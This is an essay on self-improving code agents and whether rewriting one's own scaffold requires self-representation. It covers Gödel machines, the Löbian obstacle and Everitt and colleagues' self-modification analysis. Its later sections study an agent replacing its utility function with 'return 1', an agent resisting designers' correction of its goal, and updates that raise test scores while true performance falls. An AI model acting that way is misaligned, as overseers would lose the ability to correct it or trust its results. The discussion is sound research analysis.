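# Self-improving code agents and whether rewriting one's own scaffold needs self-representation

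## What it means for a program to rewrite itself, and four ways it might represent itself

A self-improving code agent is an AI system that rewrites part of the program that runs it. Turing (1950) expected machines to modify their own programs after observing the results of their own behaviour, and called this one of the "possibilities of the near future". In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. Since 2025 researchers have built systems that test each rewrite instead of proving its benefit. One of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own repository.

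Engineers can say quite precisely how a self-improving code agent changes its files, but it is less clear what the agent has to represent about itself while doing so. A person who tries to change a habit normally thinks of the person with the habit as "me". A program that changes its own source code may not need to represent itself this way, and calling it "self-improving" doesn't settle whether it does.

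### The model and the program around it

A language model takes in a stretch of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. Training fixes the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. After that, nothing carries over from one call to the next. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call the model a "stateless inference engine". An agent therefore needs something else to hold its memory and carry out its actions.

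That something else is the scaffold, or harness, as many engineers call it: the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A coding agent is a model combined with a scaffold in this way, with tools for reading, running and changing code.

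Nearly all of the scaffold is text in files. The standing instructions for one Codex model, for example, are in a Markdown file in a public repository. An agent with a shell tool and the right permissions can open and edit such a file. Changing the weights takes data, training runs and a lot of hardware, and most people who build on a commercial model have no access to its weights. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. Improving the scaffold means moving from Σ at time t to a new Σ at time t+1 while θ stays the same. They note that this is typically faster than training and easier to reverse.

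A frozen model can perform very differently in a new scaffold. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. The comparison involved no self-editing, but it suggests how much editing a scaffold could improve a model's score.

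### A tool that edits whatever lies at a path

Suppose a programmer writes a small tool and saves it as `improve.py`:

```
def improve(path):
    code = read_file(path)
    return ask_model("Rewrite this program so that it works better: " + code)
```

A separate script puts the tool to use:

```
target = "sort.py"
candidate = improve(target)
if score(candidate) > score(read_file(target)):
    write_file("better.py", candidate)
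```

This setup has three roles. The modifier is the program that carries out the edit, here `improve.py` and the model it calls. The target is the program it edits, here a sorting routine. The outer loop is the separate script that picks the target, tests the result and decides what to keep. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between the procedure that the agent executes, which produces proposed edits, and the system-level mechanism that commits them.

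Now the programmer changes the target path to `improve.py`. The tool reads its own three lines, and the model returns perhaps ten better ones. The modifier and the target are the same program, but the tool has executed the same instructions it executed on the sorting routine. Only the path differs, and the outer loop supplied it. The model never receives the path, since the prompt contains the code but no file name. If the programmer copied `improve.py` to another folder under a different name and pointed the tool at the copy, the model would get an identical prompt.

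The scoring does have to change. The outer loop can score a sorting routine by checking whether it sorts, but to score an improver it must run each candidate on a batch of other programs and measure whether they get better. Whoever writes that test has to know what kind of program the target is, and in this example that person is the programmer.

The edited candidate is now in `better.py`, but the old code is still running. To let the edited file replace the tool, the programmer changes a second string so that the outer loop writes the winning candidate over `improve.py` and restarts the tool for the next round. Any gain in editing skill can then improve the next edit, which makes self-improvement more than a curiosity. The self-reference comes from the outer loop, which chose the tool as the target and installed the result, and the original tool contains no trace of either step.

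This arrangement is decades old. In *The Genesis of Mix*, Sestoft and Søndergaard (2024) define self-application as "a program given itself as input", and their examples include a text editor editing its own text and a compiler compiling itself. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Corrado Böhm's 1952 doctoral thesis presented a compiler written in the language it translated.

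The Rust Project's *What Bootstrapping does* describes a modern case. A build script downloads a slightly older Rust compiler and uses it to compile the current source. The resulting compiler then compiles the same source again. GCC, another widely used compiler, is compiled three times by default, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, and comparing the second and third results can then check that the compiler is working properly. In both cases the build script is the outer loop. The compiler treats its own source like any other source, and the Rust Project advises readers trying to follow the process to think of the output as "just" another program.

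A compiler that compiles its own source is partly like a self-improving coding agent. If the new source contains a better optimizer, the second pass yields a faster compiler, because the better optimizer has now worked on the compiler's own code. But people write the new source and decide how the compiler changes, whereas a coding agent at least proposes its own changes.

Applying a program to itself can be hard, usually for mundane reasons. Sestoft and Søndergaard helped to build Mix, a program that takes another program plus part of its input and produces a version specialised to that input. Running Mix on itself would, in theory, generate compilers automatically. Through the first half of 1984 this kept failing, because Mix either never finished or simplified its own code too little. The difficulty was deciding which function calls to expand in place, and annotating the program before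 specialising it eventually worked. The annotations gave Mix better information about the program it was processing, but they did not have to identify that program as Mix itself.

### Four kinds of self-representation

Self-application is the weakest sense in which a program could represent itself, and arguably it isn't representation at all. It occurs whenever `improve` runs on `improve.py`, even if nothing in the program marks that code as its own.

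Self-description is accurate information about the system's own code or performance. The run on `improve.py` already includes some, because the source goes into the prompt. An outer loop could add more, such as a log with the entry "the agent fails when files are long". This information is useful, but it is in the third person, and the same log would be useful to an engineer repairing somebody else's agent.

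With self-identification, the system also represents the agent being described as itself ("that agent is me"). Two philosophical papers from 1979 explain why even a complete description would not automatically include this.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Perry eventually realized, "I was the shopper I was trying to catch." Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but stopped the cart only after forming a new belief, "I am making a mess". No third-person belief can replace this one in explaining why Perry stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if Perry also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". A belief Perry could express by pointing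 and saying "he" is not enough either. In a variant with mirrors at the ends of the counter, Perry sees a reflection, mistakes it for another shopper and truly says, "he is making a mess". Although that belief is about Perry, it leads Perry to speed up instead of stopping.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, considers an extreme case of description in which two gods know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Even so, neither knows which god it is. In Lewis's terms, each has yet to ascribe to itself the property of living on a particular mountain. An outer loop could easily put a language model in a more limited version of this position by running ten agents in parallel and giving each a complete table of all ten agents' code and scores,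 without indicating which row is its own.

Lewis also discusses an earlier case of Perry's that fits a coding agent rather well. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, and remains lost. Lewis adds that reading can eventually help Lingens because he also has perceptions. If he learns from the books that exactly one person is in a perceptual situation like his, and that this person is Lingens, he can conclude that he is Lingens. A model editing `improve.py` has a similar clue. The sentence "Rewrite this program so that it works better" appears twice in its prompt, once as the instruction and once inside the code. The model could infer from this that the code it is editing produced the prompt. Whether a given model does so is an empirical question, but the tool runs whether or not it does.

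Philosophers disagree about whether Perry and Lewis found a special problem. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, describe an increasingly influential view that these cases are just instances of Frege's puzzle, in which someone can know a thing under two names without realising that it is one thing. They reject this view, partly because the puzzles about oneself "cannot be resolved by objective information alone". The dispute matters less for self-rewriting programs than one might expect, because even if "that agent is me" is an ordinary identity belief, a system can have a thorough description of its own code without it.

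The extra belief can also matter in practice. Suppose the code in the model's prompt breaks off halfway through a line. If the model believes that `improve.py` assembled this very prompt, it has evidence of a bug in the file it is editing, perhaps a limit on how much text the tool reads, and it can look for the bug there. Without that belief, it has little more than a defective input. However, an outer loop that logged "`improve.py` cuts off long files" would supply the same lead without any first-person belief.

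A self-concept is more demanding than any of this, because it is a lasting representation of oneself as an agent with goals, choices and a future. In the example, the outer loop might support something like it by keeping a file of notes in which successive versions record what they are trying to achieve, which edits they refused and what later versions should preserve. Because the model is stateless, a lasting self-concept has to be held either in such a file or in dispositions that training left in the weights. Self-identification can occur without a self-concept. A system could recognize during a single call that a file is its own code, fix a bug there and retain nothing afterward.

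### Two answers and two experiments

One view is that a system must model itself as an agent to rewrite itself. Editing its own decision procedure changes what it will do later, so to judge an edit, the system would seem to have to predict what its successor will choose and whether it will still pursue the same goals. A system that does this is treating itself as an agent with a future.

The rival answer is that a system's own code can be one more object to optimize. Turing gave an early version in reply to the claim that no machine can be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine solving an equation has the equation as its subject matter, and that in that sort of sense "a machine undoubtedly can be its own subject matter". If an outer loop tests every candidate and discards those that score badly, the modifier need not predict what its successor will choose.

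Much of the disagreement depends on whether a fixed outer loop or the system itself judges changes. With a fixed outer loop, a trustworthy test and an easy way to undo mistakes, it is hard to see what a self-model would add. The case for one looks stronger when the system must decide, without a trial run, whether to accept a change it cannot reverse. In Ren and colleagues' formalism, the scaffold is one of the inputs to the procedure that updates it, which requires self-application and perhaps some self-description. Their description of self-improvement as "an inherently self-referential process" therefore does not imply that a self-model is necessary.

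Two kinds of experiment bear on the question, and they support different conclusions. One is a fixed-modifier comparison, in which researchers run the system twice. In the first run, each improved version takes over the editing. In the second, the starting agent makes all the edits. For `improve.py`, the second run would mean collecting better and better candidates while always launching the original file. If the first run produces better agents, then the improved versions were worth using as editors. This would not show whether any of them identified the code as its own, since a better editor can improve code without recognising it. A tie would not show that self-representation was absent either, because the agents might have recognised their own code without becoming better at editing.

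In a relabelling test, the sequence of editors, the code, the tools and the task stay the same, and researchers change only what they tell the system about whose code it is. They tell it "this is your own source code" in one condition and "another team wrote this agent" in the other. A difference in the edits would show that the label matters, but not that self-editing leads to compounding gains, because the test can consist of a single edit that nobody installs.

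Relabelling results are also ambiguous. If the edits are the same, the model may have ignored the label, accepted it but treated it as irrelevant, or inferred from the prompt whose code it was in both conditions. If the edits differ, the words "your own" may have caused the difference by themselves, for instance by evoking the way people write about their own projects. A useful control is to present an unrelated program to the model as its own. If the edits change just as much under this false label, the effect depends on what the model was told and does not require it to have recognised its own code.

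## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must accept or reject irreversible changes to itself without a trial run, so if any self-rewriting system needs a model of itself, this kind should. The machine runs once, with no restarts, and a rewrite can replace any of its software, including the part that evaluates rewrites. In the terms of the `improve.py` example, the modifier, the target and the outer loop are all one program.

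### From the initial program to the switch

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) begins with an ordinary computer whose memory at time t is a string of bits, s(t). The computer exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment for T time steps, and some of the inputs are rewards. Its initial program, p(1), has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other, a proof searcher, runs alongside it and looks for a rewrite of p together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

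The designers define "worth making" in advance with a utility function. A typical choice is the expected sum of all the rewards still to come:

```
u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T) | s, Env ]
```

Here t is the present time, r(t) is the reward at that time, and Env is the state of the environment. E_μ is the expectation under a probability distribution μ over the environment's reactions. The designers don't need to know μ, only a set of distributions that contains it. Because the sum runs to the end of the machine's life, the machine loses any rewards it could have earned in the time it spends searching for proofs.

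The proofs start from axioms stored in p(1). Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory, and reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the value of certain inputs. Environment axioms contain whatever the designers know about the outside world. The designers also supply standard axioms for arithmetic, probability and string handling, and a definition of the utility function. Initial-state axioms list the contents of the memory at time 1, including p(1) itself, with entries such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010".

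The proof searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A proof technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append an axiom" or "apply an inference rule to two earlier lines", so it cannot insert an invalid step. Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof as a time-stamped theorem. A proof technique can also write a candidate rewriting program, `switchprog`, and call `check()` to find out whether the latest line of the proof is a target theorem. A target theorem is an inequality about one bit of memory, `switchbit`, at a time t₁ slightly in the future:

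```
u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1)  >  u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)
```

The machine runs `switchprog` if the bit is 1. Otherwise, it carries on as before and keeps searching. When `check()` finds a target theorem with time left to act on it, `check()` sets the bit to 1, waits for t₁ to pass and hands control to `switchprog`, which may overwrite all of p.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial learning algorithm has a very long set-up phase that earns nothing, while the environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever. With simple enough axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The proof only has to show that switching has a higher utility than continuing, without calculating either utility.

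Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function that the designers can formalise, provided the axioms are consistent. It states that whenever the machine switches because of a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different `switchprog` later. This follows because the right-hand side of the target theorem's inequality covers everything the unmodified machine would go on to do, including any better rewrite it would find. If a much better rewrite were about to turn up, waiting would have the higher utility and the inequality would be false.

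This argument needs the axioms to be true as well as consistent, because consistent axioms can still misdescribe the hardware or the environment. The optimum is also relative to what the initial proof searcher would have found, so an excellent program that it would never reach doesn't count against the switch.

Within those limits, a proof that a rewrite is beneficial accounts for its effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second proof searcher to supervise the first. It can replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. In *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, Schmidhuber adds that even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be globally optimal. However, the theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough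 for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine ignores every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms look circular. They are part of p(1) and they describe p(1), so they seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end. Schmidhuber's answer is that software can include a program that prints the software. The simplest case is a quine, a program whose output is its own source code. Here is one in Python:

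```
t = 't = {!r}\nprint(t.format(t))'
print(t.format(t))
```

The first line stores a template, which is the text of the whole program with a gap, written `{!r}`, where the template itself belongs (`\n` stands for a line break). The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which matches the two lines above exactly. The program uses the template twice, once as the pattern and once as the text that fills the gap, so the template never has to contain a copy of itself and there is no regress.

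A program can do other things with its own text besides printing it:

```
t = 't = {!r}\nprint(len(t.format(t)))'
print(len(t.format(t)))
```

This one prints 63, the number of characters in its own source, counting the line break between the two lines.

Kleene's recursion theorem generalises the trick. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) states that for any computable procedure f that turns every program into a program, some program e computes the same function as f(e). Suppose f takes a program's text and writes a new program that prints that text. Then e prints its own text, which makes it a quine. If f instead writes a program that counts the characters in the text, e counts its own characters. In general, a programmer can write any program as if it had access to its own source code.

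Moser and colleagues use the recursion theorem to prove a limit on every automatic gate for rewrites. Suppose a gate always halts and either accepts or rejects the replacement of program p by program q. By the theorem, there is a q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Therefore no such gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The Gödel machine is compatible with this result because it does not accept every real improvement. The program q has to contain its own code, but it represents itself no more richly than the program that prints 63.

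### One computer, described in the third person

The quine describes itself accurately only because somebody wrote the template to match its code. If a programmer adds a third line, `print("done")`, without changing the template, the program still prints the old two lines before printing "done". It doesn't detect the error because nothing in it marks the template as a description of the running program.

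The Gödel machine's axioms seem to be a description of the same kind. They specify the memory, instructions and prospects of a certain computer. An ordinary theorem prover on a second computer could use the same axioms to derive the same inequalities about the first. The symbol s refers to a particular memory roughly as "John Perry" refers to a particular shopper, so on this reading the axioms supply a self-description without self-identification.

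Two of the instructions give some reason to doubt this interpretation. One reads the memory of the computer it runs on, and always that computer, much as "I" always refers to whoever says it. It also has a problem that arises only in observing oneself. Reading the memory can change it, because the reading procedure stores its own temporary variables there. Schmidhuber's solution is a fixed routine that first checks whether the requested bits would change while being read and, if so, adds nothing to the proof. But once a result is in the proof, it is a statement about s at a certain time, in the same third-person vocabulary as the axioms.

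The other is `check()`, which turns a theorem about `switchbit` into a change to `switchbit` itself. Perry stopped the cart only after he came to believe "I am making a mess". The Gödel machine needs no corresponding theorem, because its designers connected `check()` to the memory that the axioms describe. If they mistakenly loaded machine B with axioms describing machine A, the proof searcher could prove that a rewrite is good for A, and `check()` would install it on B. There is no premise "s is this machine" for the mistake to contradict. A memory reading that clashed with an axiom might reveal the mistake, but the proofs would then contain a contradiction, from which standard logic can derive anything.

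One could reply that a first-person belief is anything that connects information about a system to that system's own actions. By that definition, the connection through `check()` would count as self-identification, but so would the wiring of a thermostat that switches on its own heater. I doubt that examining the design more closely can settle the dispute.

The practical point is the same under either definition: the designers supplied the connection, and the machine never had to infer it.

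The axioms describe more than code. The utility function gives the described computer a goal, `switchbit` gives it a choice, and the sum of rewards, which extends to the end of its life, gives it a future. These make up a self-concept, but the axioms state them in the third person. So the Gödel machine partly supports the view that a self-rewriting system must model itself as an agent. It must model an agent that is in fact itself, but no proof depends on the premise "that agent is me". Schmidhuber calls the machine "self-aware" in the sense that all of its behaviour is open to introspection and modification, which amounts to full read and write access.

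*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a more demanding requirement, that a self-improving AI needs a "faithful functional self-model", an explicit representation of how it processes inputs, makes errors and responds to its own modifications. The Gödel machine instead starts with a complete description of its structure, and can predict its behaviour only as far as it can derive it from that description. But a functional model could also be in the third person, since an engineer could use the same model to repair the system from outside.

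### Why a prover cannot guarantee its own proof system

The lever example is easy because the successor only has to press a lever. It is harder to approve a successor that will rewrite itself based on further proofs, because the present machine must establish that those proofs will be reliable without seeing them. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), an agent can reason about smarter successors only in abstract terms, because predicting their actions in detail would take as much intelligence as the successors have.

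Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study a simplified model in which an agent has a default action. A separate component, which the agent does not fully trust, may suggest another action, along with a proof in a formal theory T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default. An action includes the choice of which program to run next, so keeping the old code may also need justifying.

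Suppose the suggestion is to run a successor of the same design that checks proofs in a theory T′. The natural argument for approval is that the successor will either take its default action, which is acceptable, or act on a proof in T′ that another action is at least as good. If everything T′ proves is true, the successor will do at least as well as its default. The agent can use this argument only if T proves that the theorems of T′ are true.

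If T′ is T, this is impossible for a consistent theory. T would have to prove, for example, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T also proves that 0 does not equal 1, it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind. Löb's theorem, from 1955, gives a stronger result. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. If T proved its own reliability for all statements, it would therefore prove every statement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle to self-modifying AI.

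Simply adding the guarantee as an axiom leads to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants a button to be pressed at some point and does not care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. Either way its goal is met, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify waiting this way, so it presses the button. But the same limitation prevents it from approving plainly harmless rewrites.

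Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines also face the obstacle, on both sides of the target inequality. The machine cannot prove that a successor using the same theory will be reliable. It also cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the unmodified machine might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. It therefore cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than making no change.

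This suggests that the machine might make very few switches. It does not refute the global optimality theorem, which covers only the switches a machine does make and assumes from outside that its proof system is consistent. But the claim that no action is provably better than staying put seems too strong. In the lever example, pressing the lever earns the maximum reward from now on, so a machine that starts later must earn less, whatever it proves in the meantime. The obstacle blocks rewrites whose benefit depends on trusting future proofs, including those most likely to make self-improvement compound.

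The obstacle arises because the successor uses the same proof system, whether or not it is the same agent. The derivation does not depend on identity, so T′ could be the theory of a separate computer. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) starts from an agent that wants to delegate actions to a second agent, and describes the same issues for a machine that considers modifying its own source code. Conversely, a machine that rewrites itself to use a suitably weaker theory can avoid the obstacle while keeping its memory and goals. Proving in T that "that successor is me" would not help the agent, because it would still lack a proof that its own theorems are true.

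### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

The simplest solution is a hierarchy of theories. The lowest, T₀, is ZFC, and each higher theory adds axioms stating that the theorems of the one below are true. An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't approve another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory and prefer a 2013 result of Fallenstein's, an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves the next reliable, but only for statements of the form "for every time step, a certain computable condition holds". One such condition is "up to this time, the AI does not destroy the world". The agent can then rewrite itself indefinitely, but its designers must express the goal in that form. Fallenstein and Soares do this for a discounted sum of computable utilities.

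*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes another option, in which the successor serves only as a theorem-proving assistant, so the first agent never has to approve its actions in advance. But this successor can't take over from the first agent, which is the usual purpose of a successor.

Replacing proof with probability has not clearly helped. Christiano and colleagues proposed a probabilistic system in 2013, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Another approach is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three standard principles about knowledge and belief, combined with sentences that refer to themselves, and offers two logics that avoid it. These logics don't allow some of the reasoning that the standard ones do.

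*escaping the loebian obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an agent can believe its logic is sound without making that belief part of the logic, and can extend the belief to other agents' proofs. A reply objects that this only creates a new system, which endorses the old logic but not itself. The objection seems right if the agent acts on the belief, because a successor then inherits it as part of the agent's reasoning, and the same problem arises for the new system.

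A system can also rely on less than a full guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate that runs a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, can correctly identify improvements as measured by that limited test. But they construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. Systems that replace proof with testing, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, carry this kind of risk.

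None of these is a general solution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as accepting any outcome that meets a threshold instead of seeking the best one.

### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's group tried to implement the design in software. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on the problem in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), and Steunebrink described the state of the work in a MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). The plan had three routines: a Solver that works on tasks, a Searcher that looks for provably beneficial rewrites and can edit all three routines, and a Scheduler that divides time between the other two.

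Steunebrink considered the mechanics of self-inspection solved. A system called Sleight let running code examine and change its own variables and its call stack, the record of which functions are in progress. It divided execution into tiny blocks and could be interrupted between any two, which gave a program on a desktop computer about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A process could cripple itself in Sleight but could not crash the underlying virtual machine.

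For the proofs, Steunebrink was still encoding the rules of the system's own operation inside a program that the system runs, and listed Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. Automated theorem provers are also usually designed for data that doesn't change during a proof, but here the data included the prover's own changing state. Steunebrink was not optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for results, and was also working on a different architecture that would grow under human supervision.

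The length of the search helps to explain why useful proofs remained impractical to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their prior probability. It finds a successful technique within a constant factor of that technique's own running time, but the constant is one divided by the technique's probability. With ten equally likely instructions, a particular 30-instruction technique has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A search of 10³⁰ steps at a billion steps per second would take about 30 trillion years. Better initial probabilities or a stock of ready-made theorems would shorten the search, and Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to supply.

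A faster prover would still need suitable premises. For a coding agent, hardware axioms could in principle describe the language model exactly, since its weights are numbers. But proving that a reworded prompt will fix more bugs would also require axioms about the bugs users will report, and the proof might be at least as long as a record of running the model on them. Schmidhuber acknowledges that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output. An earlier method from the same group, the success-story algorithm, measured the effects of self-modifications and undid those that had not led to faster reward.

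In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in software verification and language models is a reason to return to proofs. Amin would require a proof for each self-modification, so that people can prove properties of a system that changes while it runs. These proofs can be much simpler than those Schmidhuber's machine needs. For example, proving that an edit never deletes a user's files requires no estimate of lifetime reward.

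### What a fixed program can simulate

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a Gödel machine cannot solve problems that no fixed program can, even though it can rewrite everything, including its method of rewriting. Lu's model starts with a resource A, which stands for all the outside answers available to the system, such as the contents of a database. The class C(A) contains every yes-or-no problem that some program with access to A can decide. The system's state includes its solver, memory, evaluator, improver and the interpreter that runs its code. Any of these can change, provided that a program with access to A could compute each change.

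Under that condition, one fixed program with access to A can simulate the entire process by computing the initial state, applying one change at a time and reading off the answer if the process stops. If the self-rewriting system always halts with the right answer, the fixed program decides the same problem, however many rewrites the system makes. Lu applies this to Gödel machines by treating both the proposed program and the proof searcher as parts of the state. No amount of self-rewriting therefore lets such a system solve the halting problem for programs with access to A, which is to decide whether any given one of them will ever stop.

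The condition excludes edits from a source that A cannot reproduce, such as an endless tape of truly random bits. Lu counts such sources as additional resources. A new resource can extend what a system can decide even if its code stays the same, as when a program that only forwards questions is connected to a more powerful source of answers. A language model running on a digital computer, with fixed decoding rules and a time limit, is not an additional resource in this sense, because a program can compute its outputs.

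This removes one possible argument for self-representation. Self-rewriting does not let programs solve an extra class of problems that might require a self-model. The simulating program treats each rewrite as a change to stored data and needs no representation of itself. However, the theorem does not rule out a self-model in the simulated system, since a faithful simulation would reproduce any self-model that system had.

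The theorem also doesn't account for speed. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, becoming faster on a growing range of inputs without deciding any new problem. Many of the rewrites Schmidhuber expects from a Gödel machine are of this kind, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. A self-model could still help a system find such speed-ups sooner, but computability theory doesn't address whether it does.

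## Planning agents that can alter their own future choices

A planning agent usually assumes that it will carry out its own plans. But if one of its actions can change its program, a different program may carry out the rest of the plan, and a plan that overlooks this can go badly wrong. To judge an edit in advance, the agent has to predict what the edited program will do, which is probably the best theoretical argument that a self-rewriting system needs a model of itself.

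*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) makes the argument precise by studying a perfectly rational planner that can make any change to itself at any time. The planner decides only by comparing expected values, without the proof that the Gödel machine needs before it rewrites anything.

### Policies, utilities and values

At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns a percept. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given the history. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1. A value function estimates how much utility will follow from an action by adding up the expected scores at every later step. It multiplies each score by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so that later scores count for less. If γ is 0.9, a score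 of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), or 10.

In this model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy that will run at the next step. An agent that always chooses its present policy never modifies itself. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, which its later self acts to maximise. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a policy already specifies how the agent responds to every possible history.

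A value function therefore has to assume something about which policy will pick the later actions and which utility function will score the results. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations:

| Value function | Picks the later actions | Scores the results |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Present policy | New utility function |
| Ignorant | Present policy | Present utility function |
| Realistic | New policy | Present utility function |

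### A chess program with three options

Their running example is a chess program that can access its own settings through a bug in a text interface. To illustrate the differences with invented numbers, suppose the program is about to play ten games. Its utility is 1 for each game the interface reports as a win and 0 for any other game, with no discounting. It currently wins 80% of its games.

Before the first game, it can leave itself alone, install a patch that raises its win rate to 90%, or use the bug to replace its utility function with `return 1`, which gives everything the top score. After that replacement it has no reason to prefer good moves, and it wins only 10% of its games by luck. The three value functions rate the options as follows:

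| Value function | Leave alone | Patch | `return 1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent installs `return 1`. In general, no policy can have a higher hedonistic value than one that always installs this function, because utility never exceeds 1 and this policy gets 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent correctly predicts its new policy. In the example, such an agent would expect to lose nine games out of ten but would still rate the option at 10, because it rates the option using the new utility function.

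The ignorant agent is indifferent between two policies that differ only in what they install at one step. In both cases, its value function uses the present policy to predict later moves and the present utility function to score them, so the two values must be equal. The agent therefore has no reason to install or avoid `return 1`, and it may break the tie either way. It also has no reason to install the patch.

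This indifference is more dangerous when an edit also has a benefit. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its later behaviour just as a deliberate edit would. Or suppose a coding agent needs to free disk space and finds a large folder that contains its own prompts. If it predicts that it will keep working as before, it will see no downside to deleting the folder. A comment on the LessWrong post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* suggests that an agent with no strong initial assumptions about its environment can succeed only if self-modification is difficult enough. Otherwise it might make itself useless before it learns how to protect itself.

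An accurate self-description might not prevent the accident. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's model of the world can include the effects of self-modification while its value function ignores those effects. The coding agent could have a correct diagram of its own files and still delete the folder if it doesn't use the diagram to predict what happens next.

The realistic agent installs the patch, but the theorem does not cover this case. Everitt and colleagues assume that the starting policy is already optimal, so no patch could improve it. Under that assumption, every policy the agent later installs does as well as the original would have done in every situation that actually arises. If a new policy would do worse after some percept, keeping the original would have a higher value, because every percept has some chance of occurring. An optimal agent would therefore not install the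 worse policy. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because the realistic value function is the expected score by the agent's original standard. Their theorem still improves on Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which covers an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain, because it allows the agent to break ties in any way. It shows that a perfect planner won't make itself worse, but leaves open whether an imperfect one can improve itself.

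The realistic agent also protects its original utility function when that function is wrong, so it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) shows how to convert any goal from a certain class into one that makes the agent accept updates. Under a further condition, the agent still performs as well, measured by the original goal. The class excludes goals that include their own preservation as an end in itself.

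### The Simpleton Gambit

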